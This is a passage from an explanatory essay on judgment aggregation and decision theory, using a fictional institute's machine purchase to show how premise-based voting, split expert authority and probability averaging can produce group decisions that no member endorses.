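The zero arises if a separate pair of members rejects each of the five premises, which are the deadline and the four links. Every premise then passes by eight votes to two, and each member accepts four of the five, but nobody accepts the whole case for the loan. This matches Nehring's condition, which requires more than eight votes out of ten for each premise in a five-premise chain. Raising the requirement to nine votes for the deadline alone is enough to ensure that at least one member accepts the whole case, because the guaranteed numbers become 9, 7, 5,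 3 and 1.

The number of members who accept every step can be as low as zero, but most votes would leave some who do. A member who wants the loan for some other purpose doesn't count as endorsing the subgoal, as with B and the climate model.

The conditions are even stricter when subgoals form a loop, which happens easily with resources that help to bring in more resources. A larger reserve might be a reason to seek bigger grants, and bigger grants a reason to enlarge the reserve. Dietrich's inequality then has to hold in both directions, so the two subgoals must have the same threshold and accepting each link must require unanimity.

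### How often this happens

Three directors who each answer Yes or No on three premises can vote in 512 ways. A premise passes if at most one director rejects it, which happens in four of the eight possible votes on it, so all three premises pass, and the purchase goes ahead, in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cases. In six of these cases, each director is the only one to reject a different premise, so nobody endorses the purchase. Exactly one director endorses it in another 36. If every answer is an independent coin toss, then 9.4 percent of purchases have no endorser, and about two-thirds go ahead although most of the directors are against them.

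Directors are usually less divided than that. If each director rejects each premise independently with probability r, a premise passes with probability (1 − r)²(1 + 2r), and one particular director is its only objector with probability r(1 − r)². Dividing one by the other, cubing the result and multiplying by the six arrangements gives the share of purchases without an endorser:

6r³ / (1 + 2r)³.

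This is again 9.4 percent at r = 0.5 and about 1.7 percent at r = 0.2. Even at r = 0.2, about 28 percent of purchases have at most one endorser out of three.

Larger boards are less likely to have no endorser at all. With coin tosses and simple majorities, the figure is 6.6 percent for five members, 4.2 percent for seven and 2.7 percent for nine. In an assembly of 101 it is below one in 700,000, because each member has a one-in-eight chance of accepting all three premises. Even in a large assembly, though, only about one member in eight is likely to accept all three. A large body that votes premise by premise therefore has good reason to worry about overriding most of its members, but it is very unlikely to override all of them if they judge independently.

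The board of ten with its chain of five steps is also unlikely to end up by chance with no member who accepts the whole chain. If every judgment is a coin toss, this happens in only about one in 4,900 of the chains that pass at every step. At a rejection rate of 20 percent, it happens in about one in 93,000. It requires the objections to be spread evenly, two to each step, with no member objecting to more than one step.

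Most published work on frequency concerns the more common problem, in which the premises pass but a majority rejects the conclusion. List calculated how often this happens with two premises in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), whose journal version is *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). For three people and evenly spread opinions, List's answer is also 9.4 percent, but the match is a coincidence. List counts cases in which a majority, not everybody, rejects the conclusion, and takes them as a share of all possible votes, including those in which a premise fails.

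As the group grows, List's figure rises to 25 percent, but a slight shift in opinion can push it much higher or close to zero. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of accepting both premises, 25 percent of accepting only the first, 25 percent of accepting only the second, and 20 percent of accepting neither. The conflict then occurs in 58 percent of groups of 51 and in almost all groups of 1,001.

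The conflict can also arise among people who are fairly good judges. Suppose all the premises are true, and each person judges each premise independently and is right more than half the time. A large group will then accept every premise. But if there are three premises and each person is right less than about 79 percent of the time on each, fewer than half of them will accept all three, and the conflict becomes practically certain as the group grows. The limit is about 71 percent for two premises and 87 percent for five. Above the limit, the probability of conflict falls toward zero as the group grows. The same happens if one of the premises is false, because a large group of such judges will reject it.

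Evidence from real votes is limited. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Voters passed two and rejected one, a combination that less than 6 percent of the sampled voters had supported. Even that small a share of California's electorate is a great many people, and nobody had to derive a further decision from the three results. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) still described the paradox's practical importance as unclear and named List's article as the only known earlier analysis of its likelihood.

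The questionable assumption in all these calculations is that a member's judgment on one premise is independent of their judgments on the others. List points out that the conflict becomes much rarer if people who are right about one premise tend to be right about the others. An unendorsed subgoal also becomes less likely if the same few sceptics reject every premise, because the other members then accept them all.

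Objections can also be spread more evenly among members than chance would produce. On the institute's board, the finance director may doubt the cost, the chief engineer the estimate and the head of research the deadline, while each trusts colleagues on the other two questions. The pattern that coin tosses produce in one purchase out of eleven would then be normal. The minutes of past meetings should show who objected to what, and so whether a particular board's objections are spread this way.

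## Checking groups in which different members settle ends and means

In many organisations, not everyone votes on every question, so the minutes don't show who objected to what. For example, a council may set the aims while a technical panel judges what those aims require, and neither body votes on the other's question. When authority is split this way, two premises are enough to produce a subgoal that no member endorses.

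This example keeps directors A and B from the original table and leaves out C. A now decides the end alone, and B decides the means-end belief alone.

| | We aim to finish this year | We will finish only with the reserve | Secure the reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A (decides the end) | Yes | No | No |
| Director B (decides the belief) | No | Yes | No |
| Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The institute buys the reserve although both directors reject the purchase. One director accepts the end and the other accepts the belief about the means, whereas any two majorities of the same board would share at least one member. Nehring takes this two-person case from Dietrich and List's *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (2004).

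The same thing can happen with a council of nine and a panel of nine. Suppose every council member wants the design finished this year and thinks the existing machines are enough, while every engineer on the panel thinks the reserve is necessary and the deadline is a mistake. Both votes are unanimous, and together they commit the institute to a purchase that all eighteen people reject. Higher thresholds inside each body can't prevent this, because Nehring's 1 − 1/K rule works only if the same people vote on every premise.

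Giving different members the final say on different questions can also distort quantities. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. One expert gives the highest figure for output per worker, €116,000, and another gives the highest figure for workers, 39 million. If each of these two experts settled the question on which their figure was highest, the panel would have to forecast a GDP of €4,524 billion, although no expert's own forecast is above €3,393 billion. An institute could similarly order too many machines if its researchers settled how many simulations to run and its engineers settled how long each one takes.

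### Expert rights and Sen's liberal paradox

In Dietrich and List's 2004 paper, half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a threshold, and the other half on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. Each half accepts the claim it decides and rejects the other, and everyone rejects the conclusion that there will be global warming. The committee must either restrict its experts' rights to decide these claims or overrule its own unanimous judgment.

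Dietrich and List prove that this conflict is general. A member has an expert right over a proposition if the group accepts or rejects it exactly as that member does. Suppose at least two members each have such a right over at least one proposition, and members may hold any complete and consistent set of views. Then no procedure can always respect those rights, make the group accept every proposition that all its members accept, and keep the group's views consistent.

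The theorem applies when the propositions on the agenda are connected. Roughly, this means that for any two of them, there are answers that are each consistent with some further set of judgments, but not when taken together. For example, "we should not secure the reserve" is consistent with "we aim to finish this year" and with "we will finish only with the reserve", but not with both at once.

The proof uses that clash. Suppose A accepts the end, B accepts the belief, and everybody rejects the purchase. Each member can do this consistently by rejecting one premise. The group must accept the end because A does, accept the belief because B does, and reject the purchase because everybody does. These three positions are jointly inconsistent. An institute that always derives the purchase from its premises avoids the inconsistency by accepting the purchase even though every member rejects it.

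Giving the rights to bodies instead of individuals doesn't avoid the problem if the bodies have no members in common. Dietrich and List's result holds even if a body can exercise its right only when all its members agree.

The theorem generalises the liberal paradox, which the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen imagined two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each decides between reading the book and leaving it unread, society ranks Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular. Dietrich and List derive this result from their theorem by treating each comparison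 as a proposition that people can accept or reject.

Sen's rights protect people's private lives, whereas an engineer's right to settle the estimate rests on knowledge. Dietrich and List think this difference matters when a group chooses between rights and unanimity. In private matters the choice depends on how much the group values liberty, but in matters of fact it also depends on which procedure is more likely to get the answer right. At the institute, the panel's question is factual, but the council's may not be.

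The conflict can also arise without any reasoning from ends to means. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (Fioravanti 2024) proves a similar result for groups that sort things into categories and must leave no category empty. Suppose the institute must give at least one project high priority. The heads of the vaccine and climate projects each decide whether their own project gets it. Each thinks the other's project should have it instead, and both think the archive should wait. If the institute follows each head's decision about their own project and their shared view about the archive, no project has high priority. *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (Herzberg 2017) extends the paradox to experts who give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

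### Why the deciding groups have to overlap

Some groups of members can settle a premise, meaning they can get it accepted or rejected whatever everyone else thinks. Nehring proves that a procedure rules out unanimity violations only if every group able to settle one premise shares a member with every group able to settle another.

Suppose the council settles the end, the panel settles the belief, and nobody belongs to both. If each body accepts its own premise and rejects the other's, both premises pass even though every member rejects one of them. If either premise is enough on its own, the opposite violation can occur when each body rejects its own premise and accepts the other's. Nehring's result covers every decision in which accepting one more premise never counts against the conclusion, including some that Dietrich and List's condition leaves out.

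Having some members in common may not guarantee that anyone endorses the subgoal. Suppose the council and the panel have five seats each, and four people sit on both. Two of these four vote with the council's fifth member to adopt the end, three to two. The other two vote with the panel's fifth member to accept the belief, also three to two. If everyone accepts only the premise they voted for, the institute buys a reserve that nobody endorses. A single shared member guarantees an endorser only if neither body can accept its premise without that person's vote.

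A board can also let everybody vote on everything but give some members more votes on certain questions. Suppose two of five directors represent the institute's funders and have two votes each on its aims, while all five directors have one vote each on technical matters. The funders' directors can pass the deadline by four votes to three, and the other three can pass the engineering estimate by three to two. Again, the board may accept both premises although each director accepts only one. This couldn't happen if all five had equal votes on both questions, or if the funders' directors had double votes on both.

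Nehring proves that this problem is general whenever the rule for each premise treats acceptance and rejection alike, as weighted majority voting does. Under such a rule, if one set of directors can't carry a premise, the remaining directors can. The funders' directors can carry the deadline but not the estimate, so the other three can carry the estimate, and the two groups share no members. The board can avoid this only if exactly the same groups can carry each premise.

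Different weights are harmless if they don't change which members can win a vote together. On a board of three, giving two directors double votes makes no difference, because any two directors can still outvote the third. The weights on the estimate also don't matter if the deadline needs every director's support, because if the board adopts the deadline, anyone who accepts the estimate has accepted the deadline too.

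### How often split authority leaves no endorser

Suppose A and B each decide whether to accept each premise by an independent coin toss. In four of the sixteen possible combinations, A accepts the end and B accepts the belief, so the institute buys the reserve a quarter of the time. In one of those four, A rejects the belief and B rejects the end, so a quarter of the purchases have no endorser. Three directors voting on the same two premises would buy the reserve just as often, but at least one of them would always endorse the purchase.

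If a finance director separately decides whether the cost is acceptable, each of the three has a three-in-four chance of rejecting at least one premise that someone else decides. The share of purchases that none of them endorses is then (3/4)³, or about 42 percent.

| Share of purchases with no endorser (coin tosses) | Two premises | Three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Three directors vote on every premise | 0% | 9.4% |
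| A different director decides each premise | 25% | 42% |

If the directors reject each premise only 20 percent of the time, the figures for split authority fall to 4 percent and 4.7 percent. But if two directors distrust each other's judgment, and so each rejects the other's premise 80 percent of the time, 64 percent of purchases would have no endorser.

Larger bodies reduce the risk if their members think independently. If coin tosses determine each member's judgments, and a council of three and a separate panel of three each decide by majority vote, just under 5 percent of purchases have no endorser. But people on the same body often share training and an outlook. If everyone on the council thinks alike and so does everyone on the panel, a quarter of purchases still have no endorser, however many members the bodies have.

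### Why organisations split authority anyway

The main reason to have different members settle ends and means is expertise. If three directors judge independently and are each right about the machines 60 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 65 percent of the time. An engineer who is right 80 percent of the time does better alone. A small gain from specialising can be enough. Fifty people who are each right 60 percent of the time on two questions would do better to split into two halves, with each half taking one question, if specialising raised each person's accuracy above about 64 percent.

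Handing decisions to the better informed doesn't always work. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reviews research on systems in which voters can pass their votes to others, who may pass them on again. According to this research, delegation isn't guaranteed to beat direct voting, and accuracy can fall when a few delegates collect most of the votes.

Expertise also affects how much weight to give A and B's joint opposition to the purchase. A opposes it because of a view about machines, which is B's subject, and B opposes it because of a view about the deadline, which is A's. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases in which people disagree about both values and beliefs, but the disagreements cancel out and produce a superficial consensus. If A knows little about machines, the directors' agreement is weak evidence that the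 institute can do without the purchase. This is a fair reason to trust the procedure more than the directors' overall answers, but the institute still has no one who can defend the whole purchase.

Splitting authority saves time, since the panel can test the machines while the council argues about the deadline, and neither has to learn the other's subject. Sometimes it is also necessary. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that if only one member of a group can carry out an action, only that member can judge whether it is feasible. If only one technician can install the machines, the rest of the institute has to rely on that technician's judgment of whether they can be installed.

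It is less clear that dividing the judgments improves accountability. When one body makes the estimate, everyone knows who should answer for a bad estimate, but not necessarily who should answer for a bad purchase. If the machines stand idle, the council can say it only set a date, and the panel can say it only answered a technical question.

### Whether talking to each other solves the problem

Suppose A and B meet before anyone signs the order, and each learns that the other opposes the purchase. If neither changes their mind, the problem remains. Nehring's analysis assumes that all the members already know one another's judgments, and the conflict still arises. Nehring adds that this assumption removes much of the reason for delegating to experts, because they have already shared the special knowledge they were expected to have.

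Dietrich and List show that a group can respect both rights and unanimity if at least one member defers to the others by adopting each colleague's view on whatever that colleague decides. The group can then adopt all of the deferring member's views. If A hears the engineers' evidence and comes to believe that the reserve is necessary, A accepts both premises and endorses the purchase. But if A only agrees to treat B's answer as settled, still no one at the institute endorses it.

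Dietrich and List's other solution is for at least one member to have no opinion on the questions that others decide. This works as long as the experts' answers can't contradict each other. A member with no opinion about the machines has no ground for rejecting the purchase, so the group isn't overruling everybody, but that member doesn't endorse the purchase either. If the council has no view on the machines and the panel has none on the deadline, the institute adopts an unendorsed subgoal without violating unanimity. This may well be the usual situation in large organisations, but the coin-toss figures don't cover it because they are based on everyone having an opinion on every question.

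Whether a meeting changes anyone's mind may depend on its agenda. List (2011), in *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, considers people who may start with any consistent views on connected questions and must finish with consistent ones. If they all agree on every question at the start, they keep those views, and each person's earlier views affect their later ones at least sometimes. List proves that if each person's later view on a question also depends only on what people previously thought about that question, and in the same way for every question, nobody can change their mind about anything.

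Real meetings may not meet these conditions, but the result is a reason to discuss the deadline and the estimate together. List argues that discussion has to cover connected questions jointly, and notes that people who find they agree for incompatible reasons may each give up the shared view. A and B might stop opposing the purchase once they compare their reasons.

As List also points out, discussing everything together has the drawback of giving people a reason to misstate their views. B doesn't want the deadline and now knows that an honest answer about the machines will lead to the purchase. B can stop the purchase by reporting that the existing machines are enough. Both directors then get the outcome they wanted, but the institute has a false engineering estimate on file, which the climate project may rely on next year.

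## Checking groups that average probabilities and values

Some boards ask their members for numbers instead of votes. Each director estimates how likely the reserve is to work and how much finishing the design would be worth, and the chair averages the estimates. Two premises can be enough to produce a subgoal that no director endorses, even if everyone answers both questions and every answer counts equally. If the same directors voted instead, and a majority accepted each premise, at least one director would have to accept both.

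Let p be a director's probability that the reserve achieves the end, meaning that the institute will finish this year if it buys the reserve and would not finish otherwise. Let v be the value the director puts on finishing this year, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reserve costs 0.2 on the same scale. A director who multiplies p by v gets the expected benefit, and endorses the purchase if that is more than 0.2.

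| | Chance that the reserve achieves the end (p) | Value of the end (v) | Expected benefit (p × v) | Buy at a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | No |
| Director B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | No |
| Institute, using averages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes |

A moderate third director may not prevent this. If C puts both p and v at 0.4, C's expected value is 0.16, and C also refuses. The averages fall to about 0.47 each, but their product is still about 0.22, so the institute buys a reserve that all three directors think is a bad bargain.

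### How disagreement inflates the group's figure

The gap between the institute's figure and its members' figures depends on the covariance of p and v. To find it, take each director's p minus the average p, multiply this by the director's v minus the average v, and average the results. Multiplying out the brackets gives

cov(p, v) = mean(p × v) − mean(p) × mean(v).

Rearranging this gives the group's figure as the members' average figure minus the covariance. For A and B the covariance is −0.16, which accounts for the difference between 0.09 and 0.25. The danger is therefore greatest when the people who most value the end have the least faith in the means. This could easily happen at the institute, where the researchers who care most about the vaccine may also know best how many things other than computing are delaying it.

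If all the directors agree on p, or all agree on v, the covariance is zero, so the group's figure is the average of the directors' figures and can't be higher than all of them. When p and v are both between 0 and 1, the covariance can't go below −0.25, so the group's figure can exceed the directors' average by at most 0.25.

A negative covariance doesn't prove that nobody endorses the purchase, because one director's p × v may be well above the average. A group will adopt a subgoal that none of its members endorses if the cost is above every member's own p × v but below the product of the average p and the average v.

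Wishful thinking has the opposite effect. If the directors who most want the design finished are also the most confident in the reserve, the covariance is positive and averaging understates the case for buying. But as long as the directors agree on the cost, averaging never rejects a purchase that they all endorse, so in a simple decision like this one it can violate unanimity only by approving a purchase that they all reject. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, mean(p) × mean(v) is at least as large as the square of the average of √(p × v). If every director's p × v is above the cost, that square is above the cost too, and so is mean(p) × mean(v).

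Disagreement about the cost does not affect the gap, because the institute subtracts the cost instead of multiplying by it. As with votes, a larger group shrinks the gap only if its members' views on the two questions are independent, because the covariance then tends towards zero.

Giving people different weights on different questions can make things much worse. For example, the institute could split authority over numbers instead of votes, taking its probability entirely from B, who knows the machines, and its value entirely from A, who speaks for the vaccine project. Its figure would then be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

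All of this assumes that the directors' values are comparable, so that 0.9 means the same for A as for B. Suppose B uses a scale ten times as large, and so values the end at 1 and puts the cost at 2. B's own decision stays the same, but the average value is now 0.95 and the average cost 1.1. The institute therefore expects a benefit of only 0.475 and now refuses, although nobody's preferences have changed. A board can reduce this problem by asking for values in a shared unit, such as the most that the institute should pay to finish on time. But if the values express how much each director cares, there may be no such unit.

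### Disagreement about probabilities alone

In the published example closest to this one, the members don't disagree about values. Nehring describes two partners who share the profits of an investment equally. The investment pays back ten times the outlay if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making if the chance of success is above 10 percent. One partner gives the first event a 90 percent chance and the second a 10 percent chance, and the other does the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9 percent and would not invest. If they average their estimates, they get 50 percent for each event and 25 percent for both together, so they invest.

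The institute's directors could disagree in the same way about a single means-end belief. Perhaps the reserve helps only if the supplier delivers by spring and the software runs on the new machines. Two directors with identical values could each be confident about a different condition and doubtful about the other.

The partners could avoid the 25 percent figure by averaging their estimates for the combined event. Both estimates are 9 percent, so the average is too. But if the group also assigns 50 percent to each event separately, independence would require 25 percent for the combined event, so the group would have to reject the partners' shared view that the events are independent.

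Which figure makes more sense depends on how the partners understand their disagreement. If they think one of them is right about everything and they can't tell who, 9 percent is correct, because success is unlikely whoever is right. On that view the events are connected, because the first event happening is evidence that the partner who expected it is right, and that partner thinks the second event unlikely. If they think each of them might be right about one event and wrong about the other, 25 percent is more reasonable. A chair who averages the probabilities for each event separately has taken the second view, probably without noticing.

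### Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility theorem

Another averaging formula might seem to be the obvious remedy. In an influential theorem, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, showed how little room there is for one. They consider groups that reason as an individual would in standard decision theory, with one set of probabilities, one set of values, and a choice of whatever has the highest expected value. They assume that

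- the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values;
- if all the members have the same probabilities, the group has them too;
- the group never chooses an option when every member prefers another one (Pareto optimality).

The only way of combining beliefs that meets all these conditions is to adopt the beliefs of one fixed member, whatever the others think.

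Adjusting the weights doesn't help in the two-director example. If the institute gives A and B unequal weights, and uses the same weights for p and v, its figure is still above 0.09 as long as both directors have some weight. At a cost just above 0.09, it therefore makes a purchase that both reject. Having a dictator for beliefs isn't always enough either. If the institute adopts B's probability of 0.9 but averages the values, it gets 0.45 and still buys.

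Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish studied the case of two decision makers. According to Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, the general result that goes back to their 1989 work is that one person dictates the group's values if no member's probabilities are a weighted average of the others', and one person dictates its probabilities if no member's values are such an average. For two people, this covers any case in which they differ on both. The three later considered whether the problem came from assuming that an outcome has the same value in all circumstances. A finished vaccine, for example, might be worth far more if there is an epidemic. In *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991), they allowed values to vary in this way and still found that two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions.

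### Which agreements should bind the group

One reply is that the group needn't always respect its members' agreement. Metschl adapts an example that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, whose results depend on which of two states the world is in. Alice gives the first state a probability of 20 percent and Bob gives it 70 percent, and they also value the results differently. Alice expects a value of 5.0 from y and 4.4 from x, while Bob expects 6.9 from y and 4.1 from x, so both prefer y. But if they average their probabilities and their values, x scores 6.0 and y scores 4.45. Raiffa thought the group should follow the averages.

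Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, turn this into a general principle, which requires a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of everything that matters to the options. Their motivating case is the reverse of the institute's, a duel that both gentlemen want because each expects to win. They prove that a group satisfies this restricted condition if and only if its probabilities and its values are both linear combinations of its members', such as ordinary averages.

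The institute can use this to defend the purchase, even though neither director endorses the reserve. A and B disagree about p, so their shared refusal doesn't bind the board, and the theorem supports the averaging that produced 0.25.

The restriction leads to a different result for Nehring's investors. They agree that success has a probability of 9 percent, so their shared refusal binds the group, even though they reached that figure in opposite ways. A board that follows Gilboa and colleagues should average its members' probabilities for the combined event and turn the investment down.

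The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different test, which Metschl also discusses. An agreement is robust if each member would keep the same preference after adopting any other member's probabilities, and only robust agreements bind the group. B would refuse with either estimate, since buying has an expected value for B of 0.09 with B's own estimate and 0.01 with A's. But with B's estimate, A's expected value would be 0.81, and A would want to buy. The agreement to refuse therefore isn't robust, so this test also leaves the institute free to buy the reserve. It does at least show that the board should discuss whether A should believe B about the machines, because the agreement depends on that.

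Metschl doubts that we can learn much about a panel of experts from the duel. Society can have its own view about a duel, whereas a decision maker who relies on a panel has no opinion apart from what the experts provide. The institute seems more like the panel. Metschl also notes that members may insist on their shared choice even when they know their reasons conflict, and it isn't clear what entitles a planner to overrule them.

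Recent papers have mostly kept the restriction on unanimity and examined how strict that restriction must be. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) still treats agreement based on conflicting beliefs as unpersuasive. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* allows each person to consider a set of probabilities possible, and finds that agreement can be spurious even when everyone has the same set. It avoids the impossibility by requiring the group to respect agreement only among people with the same values. That requirement wouldn't protect A and B, because their values differ.

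One might hope that directors who are less sure of their estimates would be easier to combine. Suppose A thinks p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 and B thinks it could be from 0.4 to 0.9, and each prefers the purchase only if it comes out ahead at every probability in their range. A 2016 theorem by Danan and colleagues allows a group of such people to respect all their agreements without ignoring anyone's values, provided that their ranges overlap and the group's own range lies within the overlap. But people usually find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, takes this into account and finds that overlap is no longer enough. Unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible, the group must give at least one member no weight at all. If A's best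 guess is 0.49 and B's is 0.5, this condition already fails. (The theorem assumes that for each member there is some pair of outcomes that matters only to that member.)

### Averaging beliefs geometrically

The result of linearly averaging beliefs can depend on whether the group averages before or after learning something, a drawback unrelated to unanimity. Suppose Nehring's investors use the linear average for every combination of events, which gives 50 percent for the first event and 9 percent for both. If they then learn that the first event has happened, the usual rule for updating probabilities says the group should give the second event 9/50, or 18 percent. But if the partners update separately and average afterwards, they get 50 percent, because the news doesn't affect either partner's view of the second event. Whoever controls the test results could therefore influence the decision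 by choosing whether to release them before or after the averaging.

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue that groups should update as individuals should, by extending the argument that anyone who doesn't can be led into a series of bets that is certain to lose. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows what this requires when members' values differ as well. The group must average values linearly and beliefs geometrically. To average two probabilities geometrically, multiply them and take the square root, do the same for the probabilities that the event won't happen, and rescale the two results so that they add up to 1:

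√(p₁p₂) / [√(p₁p₂) + √((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))].

With more than two possible states, the group takes the geometric mean of its members' probabilities for each state, then rescales the results to sum to 100 percent. Under this rule, Nehring's investors as a group give each of the four combinations of events a probability of 25 percent. They give the second event 50 percent whether they average before or after hearing about the first.

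Dietrich proves that this is the only kind of rule that updates properly, changes continuously with members' views, and respects unanimity when the members agree on all probabilities. The last condition is even weaker than Gilboa and colleagues' condition, which Dietrich thinks is still too strong because people can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons, as the investors do.

Geometric averaging doesn't change the institute's decision to buy. For A and B, √(0.1 × 0.9) and √(0.9 × 0.1) are both 0.3, and rescaling gives 0.5. The average value is also 0.5, so the institute expects 0.25 and still buys. (Dietrich's theorem excludes the case of exactly two states, where linear averaging also meets the conditions, but the formula still applies.) Making the pooled estimate more or less extreme wouldn't change the decision either. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a family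 of rules that convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and take a weighted sum. Geometric averaging of two reports gives each a weight of one half, and other weights suit people who tend to exaggerate or understate. The log-odds of 0.9 and 0.1 are equal and opposite, so any equal weights give 0.5.

| | Each member's figure | Linear averaging of beliefs | Geometric averaging of beliefs |
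|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve, cost 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.25, buy | 0.25, buy |
| Investment, listed as success or failure | 9% | 9%, refuse | 9%, refuse |
| Investment, listed as four combinations of events | 9% | 9%, refuse | 25%, invest |

The last two rows show the main disadvantage of geometric averaging, which is that the result depends on how finely the agenda divides the possibilities. A secretary who replaces "the investment succeeds" with its two conditions can reverse the decision. Linear averaging over the whole set of possibilities doesn't have this problem. Dietrich answers that people often change their estimates when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, in which case linear averages aren't stable in practice either.

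The two methods also differ in whether one member can veto an outcome. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that nobody can under linear averaging. If one engineer is certain that the reserve can't work and another gives it a 0.8 chance of working, the linear average is 0.4. The geometric average is zero, so a single overconfident engineer could rule out the reserve.

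### Geometric means and medians for every premise

If the institute uses geometric means for both p and v and doesn't rescale them, it gets 0.3 for each. Their product is 0.09, so the institute refuses, as both directors do. The product of the geometric means equals the geometric mean of the members' products, so the group's figure always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' figures. If every member's figure is below the cost, the group's is too. If the directors' costs differ and the institute also takes their geometric mean, the directors' values don't need a common scale, because changing one director's scale multiplies both sides of the comparison by the same factor.

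The drawback is that 0.3 isn't really a probability, since the institute would use the same method to give failure 0.3 as well. Nehring points out that this asymmetry causes the opposite violation when either of two events would be enough. Suppose one person gives the first event 0.9 and the second 0.1, and another person gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both think there is a 91 percent chance that at least one event will happen. The group would calculate only 51 percent from its two estimates of 0.3, and so might refuse something that both members want.

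Medians do better on boards with an odd number of members. Nehring notes that they avoid the problem for decisions that depend on two events, and the same argument applies to p and v. A majority of directors have a p at or above the median p, and a majority have a v at or above the median v. These majorities overlap, so at least one director has an expected benefit at least as high as the group's. If the group buys, that director endorses the purchase. The same reasoning with "at or below" shows that the group never refuses a purchase that every director endorses.

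This overlap can disappear when there is a third factor, as it can with majority votes. Suppose the expected value of the purchase is the product of two probabilities and a value, and each of three directors assigns 0.1 to a different one of these and 0.9 to the other two. Each director then expects 0.081. The median for each factor is 0.9, so a group that uses medians expects 0.729. Ordinary averages would give about 0.25, which is closer to what the directors expect.

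Nehring's Proposition 14 shows that no other formula works for every decision either. Suppose the institute can again buy, rent or borrow machines, and each route depends on two independent conditions. It will start the project if the chance that at least one route works is above 50 percent. The directors estimate the probabilities of the six conditions at one meeting, then again at a second meeting after getting new information.

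| | Buy: supplier delivers, budget holds | Rent: machines free, data can leave | Borrow: partner agrees, software runs | Chance that some route works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting: A | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 81% |
| First meeting: B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 81% |
| First meeting: C | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 81% |
| Second meeting: A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 18% |
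| Second meeting: B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 18% |
| Second meeting: C | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 18% |

At both meetings, every condition gets one estimate of 0.9 and two of 0.1. If the chair combines the estimates for each condition separately and ignores who gave them, the group's figure must be the same at both meetings. But all three directors want to start the project at the first meeting and none does at the second, so the group's decision must overrule all three at one of the meetings. Ordinary averages give 35 percent and unrescaled geometric means give about 12 percent, so with either method the institute would refuse at both meetings. If the bar were 30 percent, the institute would use ordinary averages to start the project at the second meeting, when no director wanted it.

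The proposition is consistent with a rule that can err only by refusing. If the institute takes the lowest estimate for each condition, its figure for the overall chance can never exceed any director's. At the first meeting, though, the institute would put that chance at 3 percent, while every director puts it at 81 percent.

### Agreeing on a causal model first

So far the directors have just reported p, but p depends on their beliefs about what causes what. One director may think that more machines mean more simulations, while another thinks the bottleneck is laboratory work. Perhaps the group should settle these causal questions before asking for probabilities. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, work out how a group might do this.

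Bradley and colleagues first consider whether averaging probabilities alone would preserve the causal information. In their example, two experts advise an aid agency that famine results from drought combined with political instability, and agree that drought and instability are independent. If the agency averages their probabilities linearly, it will treat the two as dependent unless the experts agree on the probability of one of them. Geometric averaging avoids this in simple cases like that of Nehring's investors, but it doesn't always preserve independence. Genest and Wagner, who proved these results in 1984, concluded that groups shouldn't be required to preserve independence. Bradley and colleagues think a group should preserve it where it rests on a shared causal judgment.

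They therefore propose that the group first decide which variables directly affect which others, and draw this as a diagram of arrows with no loops. The group would then average its members' probabilities for each variable given its direct causes, and multiply the results.

The first stage has its own voting paradox. One expert may think that crop yields affect famine and famine affects conflict, a second that famine affects conflict and conflict affects yields, and a third that conflict affects yields and yields affect famine. None of these views contains a loop, but a majority accepts each of the three links, and together they form one. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule can always avoid loops if it accepts any combination of loop-free views, decides each link only by the votes on that link, treats yes and no alike, and has no dictator.

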